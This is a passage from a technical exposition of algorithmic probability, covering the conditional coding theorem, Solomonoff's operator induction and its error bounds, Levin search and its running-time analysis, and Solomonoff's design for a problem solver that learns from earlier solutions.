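$$m(x\mid y)=\sum_{p:\,U(p,y)=x}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

If $y$ is the result of a million coin flips and $x$ is the same string backwards, $m(x)$ is almost certainly about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. But if a 50-bit program can reverse whatever is on the tape, $m(x\mid y)$ is at least $2^{-50}$. In program search, $y$ might be a specification and $x$ a candidate program. An irrelevant $y$ lowers the probability of $x$ by at most a constant factor, because a program can ignore the tape with a constant number of extra bits.

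With this definition the coding theorem carries over:

$$-\log_2 m(x\mid y)=K(x\mid y)+O(1),$$

where one constant covers every $x$ and every $y$. According to Vitányi, several publications referred to this theorem but nobody had written out a proof in English. His proof has three steps.

He first lists all conditional semimeasures, the lower semicomputable functions $P(x\mid y)$ whose values over all $x$ sum to at most one for each $y$. A program can list the lower semicomputable functions of two arguments, but it can't tell in advance which ones meet this condition, so it checks them as it computes them. At stage $k$ it computes the next approximation for the first $k$ values of $x$ and $y$, and it accepts the new values only if no sum exceeds one. This leaves conditional semimeasures unchanged and keeps any other function at its last accepted values.

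The second step is to mix everything on the list:

$$P_0(x\mid y)=\sum_j\alpha_jP_j(x\mid y),$$

with positive weights $\alpha_j$ that add up to at most one. The mixture is itself a conditional semimeasure, and it dominates every function on the list for the same reason that $M$ dominates the models it averages. The tape distribution $m(x\mid y)$ is on the list too, so $P_0$ is at least a constant times $m(x\mid y)$, which in turn is at least $2^{-K(x\mid y)}$. It remains to show that whenever $P_0$ gives $x$ a high probability, $x$ has a correspondingly short program.

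The third step constructs that program. We can't compute $P_0(x\mid y)$, but we can compute approximations that increase toward it. We fix $y$ and allot parts of the interval from 0 to 1 to the different $x$. Each time the approximation for some $x$ reaches a new power of one half, we reserve the next free stretch of the interval for $x$ and make it half as long as that power.

Suppose the approximations for $x$ are 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.3. The powers are 1/16, 1/8 and 1/4, so $x$ gets stretches of length 1/32, 1/16 and 1/8, about 0.22 in all. The stretches for any $x$ never add up to more than $P_0(x\mid y)$, so the stretches for all $x$ fit together between 0 and 1.

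We read each infinite bit sequence as the binary expansion of a number. The last stretch in the example, of length 1/8, is long enough to contain all the sequences that begin with some 4-bit string, and we make this string the codeword for $x$. In general, the codeword is at most three bits longer than $\log_2 1/P_0(x\mid y)$. A decoder with $y$ on its tape repeats the procedure until it reaches the codeword's stretch, and then prints $x$. Running this decoder on the reference machine adds another constant, which completes the proof.

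Vitányi's text lays out the stretches for all $y$ in one interval, but they would overflow it because each $y$ takes up at least a fixed amount of space. Ruffini's shorter sketch fixes $y$ first, and with this change the argument works.

Vitányi does not prove whether the textbook ratio is lower semicomputable, but the same list can be used to show that it isn't. If it were, it would be on the list, and $P_0$ would be at least a constant times the ratio. But for $x=K(y)$, the ratio can exceed the tape distribution by a factor that grows with the length of $y$.

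### Learning from earlier answers

Suppose we have answered a thousand yes-or-no questions and want to use them to forecast the answer to the next one. Writing the old questions and answers on the tape, followed by the new question, doesn't work. A very short program ignores the tape and prints "no", so "no" keeps at least that program's weight even if every earlier answer was "yes". More evidence therefore never brings the forecast close to certainty.

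A constant factor matters less when we rank long candidate programs, because their probabilities differ by many powers of two and it only multiplies the search time by a constant. But a forecast that compares two short answers depends entirely on such factors.

Solomonoff avoids the difficulty by giving weights to whole functions from questions to answers. He calls the method operator induction. The data are pairs of questions and answers $(Q_i,A_i)$ in no particular order. A question could be the description of a mushroom and its answer "edible" or "poisonous", or a question could be a number and its answer a noisy measurement. Each function $O_j(A\mid Q)$ gives a probability to every answer for every question. After $n$ pairs its weight is

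$$a^j_n=2^{-\ell(O_j)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}O_j(A_i\mid Q_i),$$

where $\ell(O_j)$ is the length of its shortest description. The first factor rewards simplicity, and the product rewards success on past questions. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer to a new question is then

$$P(A_{n+1}\mid Q_{n+1})=\frac{\sum_j a^j_n\,O_j(A_{n+1}\mid Q_{n+1})}{\sum_j a^j_n}.$$

In an example with three functions, "double the number" has starting weight 1/64, "square the number" has 1/128, and "guess", which gives each number from 0 to 15 probability 1/16, has 1/4. The first question is 2 and its answer is 4. Doubling and squaring both gave this answer probability 1, so they keep their weights, while the weight of guessing is multiplied by 1/16 and falls to 1/64. For the question 3, the answer 6 now has probability 0.425 and the answer 9 has 0.225. If the answer is 9, the weight of doubling falls to 0,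 and squaring has eight times the weight of guessing. The probability that the next answer is again the square is then about 0.90.

The old answers change the forecast here by eliminating functions that contradict them. A function that always says "no" loses all its weight at the first "yes", whereas the program that ignored the tape was never checked against the old answers.

### The error bound

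Suppose that the true answers come from a probabilistic rule $\mu(A\mid Q)$ with a description of $k$ bits. We write each answer as a string of bits followed by an end mark, so that at every position the next symbol $t$ is 0, 1 or the end mark. Solomonoff proves that

$$\mathbf{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sum_{t}\big(P_{ij}(t)-\mu_{ij}(t)\big)^2\Big]\le k\ln2,$$

where $P_{ij}(t)$ and $\mu_{ij}(t)$ are the two probabilities that symbol $j$ of answer $i$ is $t$. With $k=1{,}000$, the expected total is at most 693, whether there are a hundred questions or a million. The bound for sequences had an extra factor of one half because it counted only the error in the probability of a 1, while this one adds up the errors for all the symbols.

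The proof again uses dominance. For any list of questions, the mixture gives the answers at least $2^{-k}$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives them. The questions appear only as conditions on both sides of this comparison, so the bound holds regardless of who chose them or whether any program could have generated them.

Solomonoff admits that this looks too good. If we ask a system about algebra until its errors are tiny and then switch to linguistics, nobody would expect the errors to stay small. He explains that $k$ jumps, because a rule that can answer questions on both subjects has a much longer description than one that covers only algebra.

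$k$ can change even though the true rule stays the same. As long as all the questions are about algebra, every rule that gives the right answers in algebra describes the data equally well, so we can use the shortest of them in the bound. Suppose that rule takes 2,000 bits, while the shortest rule for both subjects takes 7,000. The switch to linguistics then raises the cap on the total from about 1,390 to about 4,850, which leaves room for many bad answers in linguistics. If the two subjects share concepts, the rule for both is shorter and $k$ rises by less.

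The bound offers limited reassurance because the relevant $k$ depends on which questions are still to come. A run of good answers therefore guarantees nothing about questions of a new kind.

Like $M$, this mixture is incomputable, so Solomonoff keeps a finite number of functions and tries to make their total weight as large as possible in the time available. No one can know whether a given function has the greatest weight, so in practice operator induction becomes a search for good functions.

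### Modelling the questions as well

Solomonoff gives an alternative. We treat each pair $(Q_i,A_i)$ as a single object, build a universal mixture over sets of such objects, and use it to get a joint probability $P(Q,A)$ for the next pair. Then we divide, as in the textbook ratio:

$$P(A\mid Q)=\frac{P(Q,A)}{\sum_{A'}P(Q,A')}.$$

This method also converges, but it has to find regularities in the questions, which don't need to be predicted. Solomonoff thinks this is probably more work than necessary, though he says it depends on the problem. For instance, if an examiner picks questions with a particular rule in mind, the choice of questions may reveal the rule, and a joint model can use that information.

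Later work on sequences that alternate between inputs and labels supports his preference. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films. A short program can do this, but any realistic distribution over film files is very complicated. If such a distribution takes a million bits to describe and the classifier takes 500, the usual bound for the joint sequence is about 347,000, nearly all of it due to the film distribution. Conditioning on the films reduces the bound to about 347 plus a constant.

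The inputs may not come from a computable source, and then the usual convergence theorem doesn't apply to the joint sequence. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) studied sequences in which every even bit repeats the bit before it and the odd bits are arbitrary. They proved that the normalised version of $M$ eventually predicts the repeated bits with near certainty, and that the same holds for any computable rule that fixes some of the bits. The unnormalised version can fail even on the repeated bits, because the share of programs that stop producing output need not tend to zero. This surprised them, since normalisation rarely matters elsewhere in the theory. Their proof relied on an unpublished theorem and did not establish how fast the predictions converge.

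Bauwens and Kuznetsov supply rates. Suppose a $k$-bit program computes the labels within a fixed, computable time limit. With joint modelling, the sum of the squared errors on the labels is at most of order $k^3\log^4k$. The sum of the errors themselves, without squaring, can grow without limit. This happens even when the correct label is always 0: for infinitely many $N$ there are inputs for which the first $N$ errors add up to at least a constant times

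$$\frac{\log N}{(\log\log N)^2}.$$

For a billion examples, with logarithms to base two, this expression is only about 1.2, so the growth is of little practical concern.

Their alternative is online probability, in which a new input leaves the probability of the record unchanged and only the labels can lower it. The sum of the unsquared errors is then at most $k\ln2$ plus a constant, with no time limit on the classifier. For $k=1{,}000$ that is about 693 plus the constant, while the joint bound on the squared errors is in the trillions. The joint bound may be far from tight, so this doesn't prove that joint modelling is that much worse. Online probability resembles operator induction, except that a label may also depend on earlier inputs and labels. AIXI treats an agent's actions as inputs of this kind.

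The right way to condition therefore depends on the task. Sequence prediction uses $M(xy)/M(x)$, since the past data are evidence about their source. For a single problem, the problem's description $y$ goes on the auxiliary tape, and each candidate $x$ is ranked by $m(x\mid y)$. Operator induction is better for a stream of problems, with the problems as questions and their solutions as answers, because functions that worked on earlier problems get more weight on the next one.

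## Levin search, and how much time a conditional distribution saves

Ranking candidates by $m(x\mid y)$ determines which one to try first, but because of the halting problem, it can't determine when to give up on that candidate. Levin search avoids this decision by running many candidates and dividing the time among them in proportion to their probabilities.

### The algorithm

Each candidate $j$ is a program that may print a proposed solution. Let $p_j$ be its probability, and let $t_j$ be the number of steps it takes to run the candidate and check what it prints. The probabilities must add up to at most one. If we give every $\ell$-bit program on a prefix machine the probability $2^{-\ell}$, the Kraft inequality guarantees this. In the version that Solomonoff describes, the search goes as follows:

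1. Choose a small number of steps $T$.
2. Run each candidate for at most $Tp_j$ steps, and stop the whole search if one of them prints a solution that passes the check.
3. If none does, double $T$ and repeat step 2.

Each round is finite even though there are infinitely many candidates, because a candidate gets at least one step only if $p_j\ge1/T$, and at most $T$ candidates can be that probable. When $T$ is 1,024, the search runs only programs of ten bits or fewer.

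Suppose there are three candidates. A has probability 1/2 and never halts. B has probability 1/4 and prints a wrong answer after 20 steps. C has probability 1/8 and prints the right answer, which takes 10 steps including the check. If $T$ starts at 8, the candidates use these numbers of steps:

| $T$ | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 28 |
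| 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 56 |
| 128 | 64 | 20 | 10 | 94 |

The search succeeds in the fifth round, after 199 steps in all. A would have run forever, but it never got more than half of $T$, and the search didn't have to determine whether A would halt.

### Why the search takes about 2t/p steps

Consider a solution with probability $p$ and test time $t$. The search finds it in the first round where $Tp\ge t$, that is, where $T\ge t/p$. Because $T$ doubles each time, this first value is less than $2t/p$, provided that the search started below $t/p$. A round takes at most

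$$\sum_j Tp_j\le T$$

steps. If the search saves the state of every unfinished candidate and resumes it in the next round, then by the end of the round no candidate has used more than $Tp_j$ steps in total. The whole search therefore takes at most $T$ steps, which is less than $2t/p$.

The search in the table restarts each candidate in every round, so its total is at most $T+T/2+T/4+\dots$, which is less than $2T$ and so less than $4t/p$. In the example, $t/p$ is 80, so the bound is 320 steps for restarting and 160 for resuming. The actual totals are 199 and 94.

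Solomonoff gives $2t/p$ for the version that restarts. In *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, Chedid (2017) reproduces a proof, which he credits to Solomonoff, that assumes the last value of $T$ is exactly $t/p$. If $t/p$ is just above one of the values of $T$, the search needs another round and can take nearly twice as long. But a factor of two hardly matters when $1/p$ may be in the billions.

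Doubling is the best choice for the version that restarts. If we multiply $T$ by $r$ each time, the same argument gives a bound of

$$\frac{r^2}{r-1}\cdot\frac{t}{p},$$

which is smallest at $r=2$. Tripling gives 4.5 in place of 4, and so does multiplying by 1.5.

We can also run all the candidates in parallel, giving candidate $j$ a fraction $p_j$ of the computing time. The solution then finishes after at most $t/p$ steps. Solomonoff notes that this takes far more memory, because the computer has to store the state of every program it has started. He calls $t/p$ the conceptual jump size of a problem and uses it to measure how hard the problem is for a particular machine.

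The proof requires only that the probabilities add up to at most one, so it holds even if they are unrelated to which candidates are likely to work. But bad probabilities make $p$ small for the solutions we need.

### What Levin claimed

*Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973) is mainly about how hard certain well-known search problems are. The search method is the second theorem of this two-page paper. It applies to problems with many instances, such as factoring numbers of any size. If a 100-bit program solves every instance, Levin search takes at most about $2^{101}$ times as long as that program, including the time for checking. This factor is about $2.5\times10^{30}$, but it is the same for a ten-digit number as for a ten-thousand-digit one. Up to a constant factor, Levin search is therefore as fast as the fastest program for the problem, even if nobody has discovered that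 program.

If P equals NP, Levin search already finds solutions to NP problems quickly, even though nobody has proved that the two are equal. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. The question whether P equals NP, the best-known open question in computer science, asks if a computer can also solve all of these problems quickly. If it can, then a fast program exists, and Levin search already runs it along with all the others. Chedid writes that Levin's algorithm would give fast solutions once somebody had proved that P equals NP, but the algorithm doesn't need the proof. The constant factor could still make the search useless in practice, and the search never stops if an instance has no solution.

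Hutter later reduced the factor to about five for problems where one can prove that a program is correct and how long it takes, but his method adds a very large constant to the running time.

### The check

Levin search stops when a candidate passes the check, so the check must be reliable. Each check also adds to the search time, since $t$ includes it. If testing a candidate requires a day-long experiment, a solution with probability one in a million may take more than 2,700 years to find. Schaul and Schmidhuber (2010), in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, describe the method as asymptotically the fastest if we know nothing about the problem except that there is a fast way to verify solutions.

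Many mathematical problems meet this condition. In his 1986 paper, Solomonoff writes them in the form $M(x)=c$, which McCarthy had suggested at Dartmouth, where $M$ is a known program and $x$ is an unknown input. If the problem is to integrate $xe^{x^2}$, then $M$ is a program that differentiates formulas. Checking that $\tfrac12e^{x^2}$ is a solution is easy with $M$, but finding this formula is harder. If the problem is to prove a theorem, $M$ checks each step of a proposed proof.

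There is often no such check when we want the best of something, such as the travelling salesman's shortest route. Solomonoff therefore sets a time limit and asks for the best result within it. If the candidates run side by side for $\tau$ seconds, every candidate with $t_j/p_j\le\tau$ finishes, and we keep the result with the highest score. In an hour, a candidate with a probability of one in a million finishes if it takes at most 3.6 milliseconds to run.

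A check can also be too weak. Suppose we want to learn a function from one example, which maps 7 to 49. "Square the input", "multiply by 7" and "print 49" all pass, and roughly speaking, the search stops at whichever has the smallest $t/p$. Hernández-Orallo (2018) points out in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* that with only a few instances of a task, a program can store the answers in a table. He also considers tasks that involve chance, where a poor candidate may pass once by luck. The search time then has to include enough repetitions to establish, with a chosen degree of confidence, that the candidate is good enough.

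### The best order for trying candidates

If we know how long each test takes, we can order the tests the way Solomonoff (1986) orders bets in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*. He imagines a gambling house where all bets have the same prize. Bet $i$ costs $d_i$ dollars and wins with probability $p_i$, the bets are independent, and we can make each only once. He says that to spend as little as possible on average before winning, we should always choose the remaining bet with the largest $p_i/d_i$. For a search, we replace the cost $d_i$ with the time $t_i$.

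He gives no proof, but we can prove it by exchanging neighbours. Suppose that A and B are next to each other on the list, and let $q$ be the probability that none of the earlier candidates works. If A comes first, we always spend $t_A$ on reaching this point, and we also spend $t_B$ if A fails. The expected time for the two orders is

$$q\,[t_A+(1-p_A)t_B]\qquad\text{and}\qquad q\,[t_B+(1-p_B)t_A].$$

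The first minus the second is $q\,(p_Bt_A-p_At_B)$. This is negative exactly when $p_A/t_A>p_B/t_B$, so the candidate with the larger ratio should come first. Swapping A and B doesn't change the expected time spent on any other candidate, because the probability that both fail is the same in either order. Any finite list that isn't in order of decreasing $p/t$ has two neighbours in the wrong order. We can swap such neighbours until the list is sorted, and each swap reduces the expected time.

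Solomonoff's theorem doesn't cover the case in which at most one candidate can be right, but nearly the same calculation does. The probability of still searching after A fails is now $q-p_A$, so the two expected times are $qt_A+(q-p_A)t_B$ and $qt_B+(q-p_B)t_A$. Their difference is $p_Bt_A-p_At_B$, which gives the same rule.

For example, suppose method A takes an hour and works with probability 0.5, while method B takes ten minutes and works with probability 0.2. If we start with A, the expected time is $60+0.5\times10=65$ minutes. Starting with B gives $10+0.8\times60=58$ minutes, although B is less likely to work.

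Statisticians know the second case as the problem of finding an object hidden in one of several boxes. David Blackwell showed that we should always search the most inviting box next. Assaf and Zamir (1985), in *Optimal Sequential Search*, find that this rule still holds for a single object when the searcher is uncertain about the probabilities themselves, but that the best strategy may be very different with several objects.

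The rule can also fail when candidates tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose A and B rest on the same assumption, which is true with probability 0.5, and both work if it is true. C works with overall probability 0.4, but only if the assumption is false. Each test takes a minute. The rule gives the order A, B, C, with an expected time of 2 minutes. But once A has failed, B is certain to fail too, so trying C next reduces the expected time to 1.6 minutes. This limitation matters for program search because programs that differ in one instruction often fail for the same reason.

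Levin search starts without the test times, but when the candidates run side by side, they finish in order of increasing $t_j/p_j$, the order given by the rule. The extra time goes to candidates that haven't finished when the search finds the solution.

Solomonoff claims, again without proof, that the search takes at most twice as long as the fastest possible method if all our knowledge is in the probabilities and we can learn a candidate's running time only by running it. If we revise the probabilities during the search, the factor becomes four. He warns that a superficial reader might think he claims to have solved most of the problems of artificial intelligence. The first condition is strong, because somebody has to put everything we know about the problem into the distribution before the search starts.

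### Drawing candidates at random

We could also draw candidates at random from the same distribution and test each one. Suppose there are $N$ candidates, exactly one is right, and candidate $s$ is the right one with probability $p_s$. If it is $s$, we need $1/p_s$ draws on average to hit it. Averaging over the possible solutions gives

$$\sum_s p_s\cdot\frac1{p_s}=N.$$

The expected number of draws equals the number of candidates, whatever their probabilities. We draw the probable candidates early but keep redrawing them after they fail, which cancels all the benefit of knowing they were probable.

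With 1,000 candidates whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, random drawing takes 1,000 tests on average. Going down the list takes about two. If we have to draw at random, perhaps because we can't keep a list of what we have tried, we should flatten the distribution by drawing each candidate in proportion to the square root of its probability. This is the best possible choice, and the expected number of draws is then

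$$\Big(\sum_s\sqrt{p_s}\Big)^2,$$

or about 5.8 in the example.

However, going down the list is so much faster here only because each wrong candidate fails after one short test. If wrong candidates keep running until the search cuts them off, Levin search takes about $t/p_s$ steps to find $s$, and the average over the possible solutions is again about $N$ times $t$. Without a time limit, random drawing would get stuck on the first program it draws that never halts.

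### How much a hint saves

Now suppose that we have side information $y$, such as a description of the problem or a file of solutions to earlier ones. Without it, the ideal probability of a solution $s$ is about $2^{-K(s)}$. With $y$ on the auxiliary tape it is about $2^{-K(s\mid y)}$, by the conditional coding theorem. The test time is the same in both cases, so the bound on the search time falls by a factor of

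$$\frac{2t\cdot2^{K(s)}}{2t\cdot2^{K(s\mid y)}}=2^{K(s)-K(s\mid y)},$$

up to a constant factor. The exponent is the number of bits that $y$ saves in describing $s$, and each of these bits halves the bound.

If the solution takes 60 bits to describe and each test takes a microsecond, $t/p$ is about 36,500 years. If $y$ reduces the description to 25 bits, $t/p$ is 34 seconds.

In one of Solomonoff's examples, a machine has to learn what arithmetic problems mean from cases such as "35, 41, +", with the answer 76. If all 16-bit numbers are equally probable, the answer has a probability of 1/65,536. Solomonoff gives the machine seven symbols, three that refer to the parts of the problem and four that stand for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. The program "first part, second part, add" uses three symbols, so it has a probability of $1/7^3=1/343$. Being able to refer to the problem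 makes the answer about 190 times as probable, and the same program also works for other additions.

Earlier solutions can help in the same way. If a new program can refer to stored solutions without spelling them out, it becomes shorter, and the constant factor in Levin search falls exponentially with the reduction in length. Chedid stresses this idea of Solomonoff's, which he thinks too few people appreciate.

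In another example, Solomonoff assumes a test time of $10^{-6}$ seconds and a solution with probability $10^{-16}$. Then

$$\frac tp=\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-16}}=10^{10}\text{ seconds},$$

which is more than 300 years. Now suppose that regularities in earlier solutions let us describe new ones in half as many bits. The code for this solution shrinks from about 53 bits to 27, its probability rises to $\sqrt{10^{-16}}=10^{-8}$, and $t/p$ falls to 100 seconds. Halving the length of the code is therefore as good as having a computer a hundred million times faster.

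As evidence that a factor of two is realistic, Solomonoff cites a text compressor that shrank a 71-kilobyte file of LISP code by a factor of 6.33. Much of this compression came from abbreviating long function names, which doesn't help in finding new functions. He guesses that without these abbreviations, the factor would still be more than two and perhaps as much as three.

That estimate is an average over a whole file, but search time grows exponentially with the compressed length of each solution. Suppose there are two solutions of 53 bits each, and compression reduces one to a third of its length and the other to two thirds. Together they still compress by a factor of two. But $t/p$ is about 0.2 seconds for the first and 13 hours for the second, far longer than the 200 seconds for the pair estimated from the average. A solution that needs a new idea will usually compress badly.

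### The exhaustive-search difficulty

The saving formula has a flaw that becomes visible when $y$ states a problem with checkable solutions. Consider the program "go through all strings in order, apply the check in $y$ to each, and print the first that passes". Its length is some constant $c$, which doesn't depend on the problem, because the program reads the problem from the tape. If $s$ is the first solution, then

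$$K(s\mid y)\le c\qquad\text{and}\qquad m(s\mid y)\ge2^{-c}.$$

So the ideal conditional distribution gives the first solution of every such problem at least a fixed positive probability, however hard the problem is.

For example, let $y$ ask for the smaller factor of a 60-digit number that is the product of two 30-digit primes. Suppose the exhaustive-search program takes 30 bits and each check takes a microsecond. Then $t/p$ is at most $2^{30}$ microseconds, or about 18 minutes. For a 600-digit number, it would be only slightly longer, because the check itself would take a little longer.

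The calculation is correct. Given a list of strings in decreasing order of $m(s\mid y)$, we could find the factor by checking the first $2^{30}$ entries. But we would have to produce the list first. If we approximate $m(s\mid y)$ from below by running programs, the exhaustive search adds nothing to our estimate for $s$ until it has printed $s$, and by then it has solved the problem, so the time we save on searching is spent computing the distribution.

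To see how much work must be hidden there, suppose a machine could quickly compute the total weight $m$ gives to all strings that begin with any string $w$. We could then build the solution bit by bit. At most $2^c$ beginnings of the same length can have a weight of $2^{-c}$ or more, since their weights add up to at most one. We would keep these, extend each by 0 and by 1, and query the machine again. A 100-bit solution would take at most $100\times2^{c+1}$ queries, which for $c=30$ is about $2\times10^{11}$, compared with about $10^{30}$ strings of that length. Fast access to $m$ would therefore make every problem with a fast check and a reasonably short solution easy, up to a fixed factor.

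The difficulty remains if the candidates are programs that compute the answer. A slightly longer version of the exhaustive search can find the answer and then write a program that prints it. This second program is fast, and it has a high probability under $m(\cdot\mid y)$ because that probability doesn't depend on how long the program took to write.

### Counting the running time

Levin's time-bounded complexity, $Kt$, does count that time. Chedid defines it for single strings, and with side information it becomes

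$$Kt(s\mid y)=\min_p\{\ell(p)+\log_2t:\ U(p,y)=s\text{ within }t\text{ steps}\}.$$

Doubling the running time adds as much to $Kt$ as one more bit of program. A program with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$ has a ratio of time to probability of $t/p=t\cdot2^{\ell(p)}$, whose logarithm is $\ell(p)+\log_2t$. So apart from the time for checking, $2^{Kt(s\mid y)}$ is the smallest $t/p$ of any program that prints $s$ given $y$, and listing strings in order of increasing $Kt$ amounts to a Levin search. Hernández-Orallo uses the same quantity to define the difficulty of a task, as the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find an acceptable way of doing it and verify that it works.

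Unlike $K$, $Kt$ is computable. A program that simply prints $s$ gives an upper limit on $Kt(s\mid y)$, and only finitely many combinations of program and running time lie below that limit, so we can try them all.

In the factoring example, assume that a computer performs a billion steps per second and that each check takes 1,000 of them. Suppose also that there is a good factoring method which takes 5,000 bits to write out and finds the factor in $2^{30}$ steps, or about a second. The computer could arrive at the factor in several ways:

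| Way to produce the factor | Program length (bits) | $\log_2$ of running time | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print it from a stored copy | 114 | 7 | 121 |
| Try every number | 30 | 110 | 140 |
| Use the good method, written out in full | 5,000 | 30 | 5,030 |
| Call the good method from a library on the tape | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Exhaustive search takes about $10^{30}$ checks, so its running time adds 110 bits. This removes its advantage and makes it slightly worse than guessing the factor outright. A search that starts from nothing has no realistic chance of discovering the good method while solving this one problem. With the library on the tape, the same method brings the search down to about $2^{50}$ steps, or 13 days. Without the library, the best entry is the stored copy, which takes $2^{121}$ steps, or about $10^{20}$ years.

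The saving formula still holds with $Kt$ in place of $K$, so side information $y$ divides the bound by $2^{Kt(s)-Kt(s\mid y)}$. Using $Kt$ also gives a more sensible limit on how much a hint can save. A program can always compute the hint first and then use it, so a hint saves at most about $K(y)$ bits measured by $K$, and $Kt(y)$ bits measured by $Kt$. Suppose a 50-bit program takes a year to compute a table. Measured by $K$, the table can save at most about 50 bits, because $K$ ignores running time. At a billion steps per second, a year's running time adds another 55 bits to $Kt$, so the table may save up to about 105 bits.

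It follows that a usable guiding distribution, the one by which a search divides its time, has to work within a time limit. Suppose it takes $G$ seconds to prepare and $g$ seconds for each candidate. The search then takes at most about

$$G+\frac{2(t+g)}{p}$$

seconds. In Solomonoff's example, a day of preparation that raised $p$ from $10^{-16}$ to $10^{-8}$ would be time well spent, but 400 years would not. If the guide took a millisecond for each candidate, while a test takes a microsecond, it would have to make the solution about a thousand times as probable just to break even.

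Solomonoff's later work includes a limit of this kind. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*, he summarizes a 2002 report on machine learning and uses "probability" to mean the estimate from the best model we can find in the available time.

Like every computable distribution, a guide with a time limit misses some regularities. For any $n$, a short program can evaluate the guide on all $n$-bit strings and print the least probable one. This string has a short description, but the guide gives it a probability of at most $2^{-n}$. Missing it does not harm a search, because the short program has to evaluate the guide on $2^n$ strings before it prints anything, which takes at least as long as trying all the $n$-bit strings in turn.

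## Solomonoff's design for a problem solver that learns

Solomonoff designed a machine that would use the problems it had already solved to build the distribution guiding its search. The idea is older than Levin search. According to Gács and Vitányi, his 1956 manuscript "An Inductive Inference Machine" already stressed training sequences and the use of earlier solutions on harder problems. He published a version with Levin search in 1986 and was still revising the design in his 2010 paper.

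Solomonoff wanted a program that could solve most scientific problems much better than people can. In his 2003 lecture, he contrasts this with the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote around 1960. If that program took hours to solve a problem, it took just as long when given the same problem the next day.

### One cycle

The machine starts with a few problem-solving techniques and a simple General Conditional Probability Distribution (GCPD). The GCPD takes the description of a problem as its condition and gives each technique's probability of being the best way to solve that problem. The machine divides its time among the techniques according to these probabilities.

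Solomonoff sketched a small version in 1986, with a "planner" that chooses among four methods. One splits a problem into subproblems, one transforms it into equivalent problems, one solves algebraic equations and one integrates formulas. If the problem is to integrate $xe^{x^2}$ and the planner gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.6, then in a minute of computing they get 6, 15, 3 and 36 seconds respectively.

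The first two methods send their results back to the planner. If the second substitutes $u$ for $x^2$, half the integral of $e^u$ remains. Suppose the planner now gives the integration routine a probability of 0.9. The plan "substitute, then integrate" has probability 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and if it needs two seconds of computing, it finishes after about nine seconds. Plans can have any number of steps, but each step multiplies the plan's probability by another probability, so plans with many steps get little time.

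The GCPD gives the probability that a technique is the best one for a problem, meaning the quickest, rather than the probability that it works. Apart from ties, only one technique is the quickest, so these probabilities add up to one, as Levin search requires. Probabilities of success can add up to more than one, because several techniques may work on the same problem.

The initial techniques include Levin search, which keeps the machine general. If Levin search over all programs always gets at least 5 percent of the running time, the machine takes at most twenty times as long as Levin search alone, however bad its other techniques are.

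After solving the problem, the machine may change, add or delete techniques, and it revises the GCPD so that the next search starts from better probabilities.

### What "probability" means here

Solomonoff warns in his abstract for the NIPS workshop that a "probability" in this design is only an estimate from the best model found within the time limit. This makes the guide computable by definition, because the machine uses whatever model it has when time runs out. It also means the same solution may get a different probability on a faster computer or a month later.

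Elsewhere Solomonoff calls such estimates resource bounded probability and notes that some of their properties are quite different from those of the ideal. The bound on the search time still holds, since it requires only that the probabilities add up to at most one. But the convergence theorem no longer applies, because it relies on dominance, and no computable guide dominates all the others. The machine therefore searches nearly as well as its guide allows, but the guide is not guaranteed to become good.

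The time limit does remove the difficulty with exhaustive search, because a model that has to produce its estimates within a second can't include the result of a search that takes a thousand years.

### Updating the guide by compression

In the simplest version of the 2010 design, a problem is an input with its correct output, and a solution is a program that produces that output from the input. The machine writes its programs in a language such as Lisp or Forth, whose grammar determines which symbols may come next. If $k$ symbols are allowed, each initially has probability $1/k$. After solving a problem, the machine adds the new program to the list of earlier solutions and compresses the whole list.

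A compressed list yields probabilities because a good code uses about $-\log_2p$ bits for something with probability $p$. Suppose the solutions so far compress to 900 bits. If the list takes 925 bits with one candidate added and 940 with another, the first candidate has probability $2^{-25}$ and the second $2^{-40}$, so the search gives the first about 33,000 times as much time. In practice, the machine uses the compressor's predictions to build candidates one symbol at a time instead of compressing the list again for each candidate.

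The 1986 version compresses the problems together with their solutions. If the old data take 1,000 bits and the new problem and its solution take 60 alone, the update succeeds to the extent that it encodes everything in fewer than 1,060. Solomonoff allows the update about as much time as the machine spent solving the problem. He compares the result to Kepler's laws, which summarised Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets and also made Newton's laws much easier to find.

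### From counting symbols to reading the problem

How much a solution's probability rises depends on what the predictor takes into account. In the earlier arithmetic problems with seven program symbols, for example, "first part, second part, add" begins with a probability of 1/343.

The crudest predictor is Laplace's rule, now with $k$ possible symbols. If a symbol has occurred $n_A$ times among $n$ symbols, its next probability is

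$$\frac{n_A+1}{n+k}.$$

After two additions and one multiplication, the machine has stored nine symbols. "First part" and "second part" have each occurred three times and "add" twice, so the addition program now has probability 4/16 × 4/16 × 3/16, or about 1/85. But the rule ignores the order of the symbols. After very long training with all four operations equally common, "first part" and "second part" each make up a third of the symbols and "add" a twelfth, so the program's probability is only 1/108.

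Prediction by partial matching, or PPM, is a fast method of text compression that estimates each symbol from the symbols just before it. In the stored solutions, "second part" always follows "first part", and one of the four operations comes next. PPM therefore makes the first two symbols nearly certain and gives the third a probability of 1/4, so the whole program has a probability of about 1/4.

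PPM can't do better if the list contains only solutions, because the plus sign is in the problem. The ideal guide is a function $G(I,x)$ of both the problem $I$ and the part $x$ of the candidate written so far. $G$ can use the plus sign to predict "add" with probability close to one. Solomonoff says that $G$ should be able to represent any computable function, and that few prediction systems allow this.

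These differences multiply in longer programs. If a solution consists of ten such fragments and a test takes a microsecond, $t/p$ is nearly seven million years with Laplace's rule and about one second with PPM.

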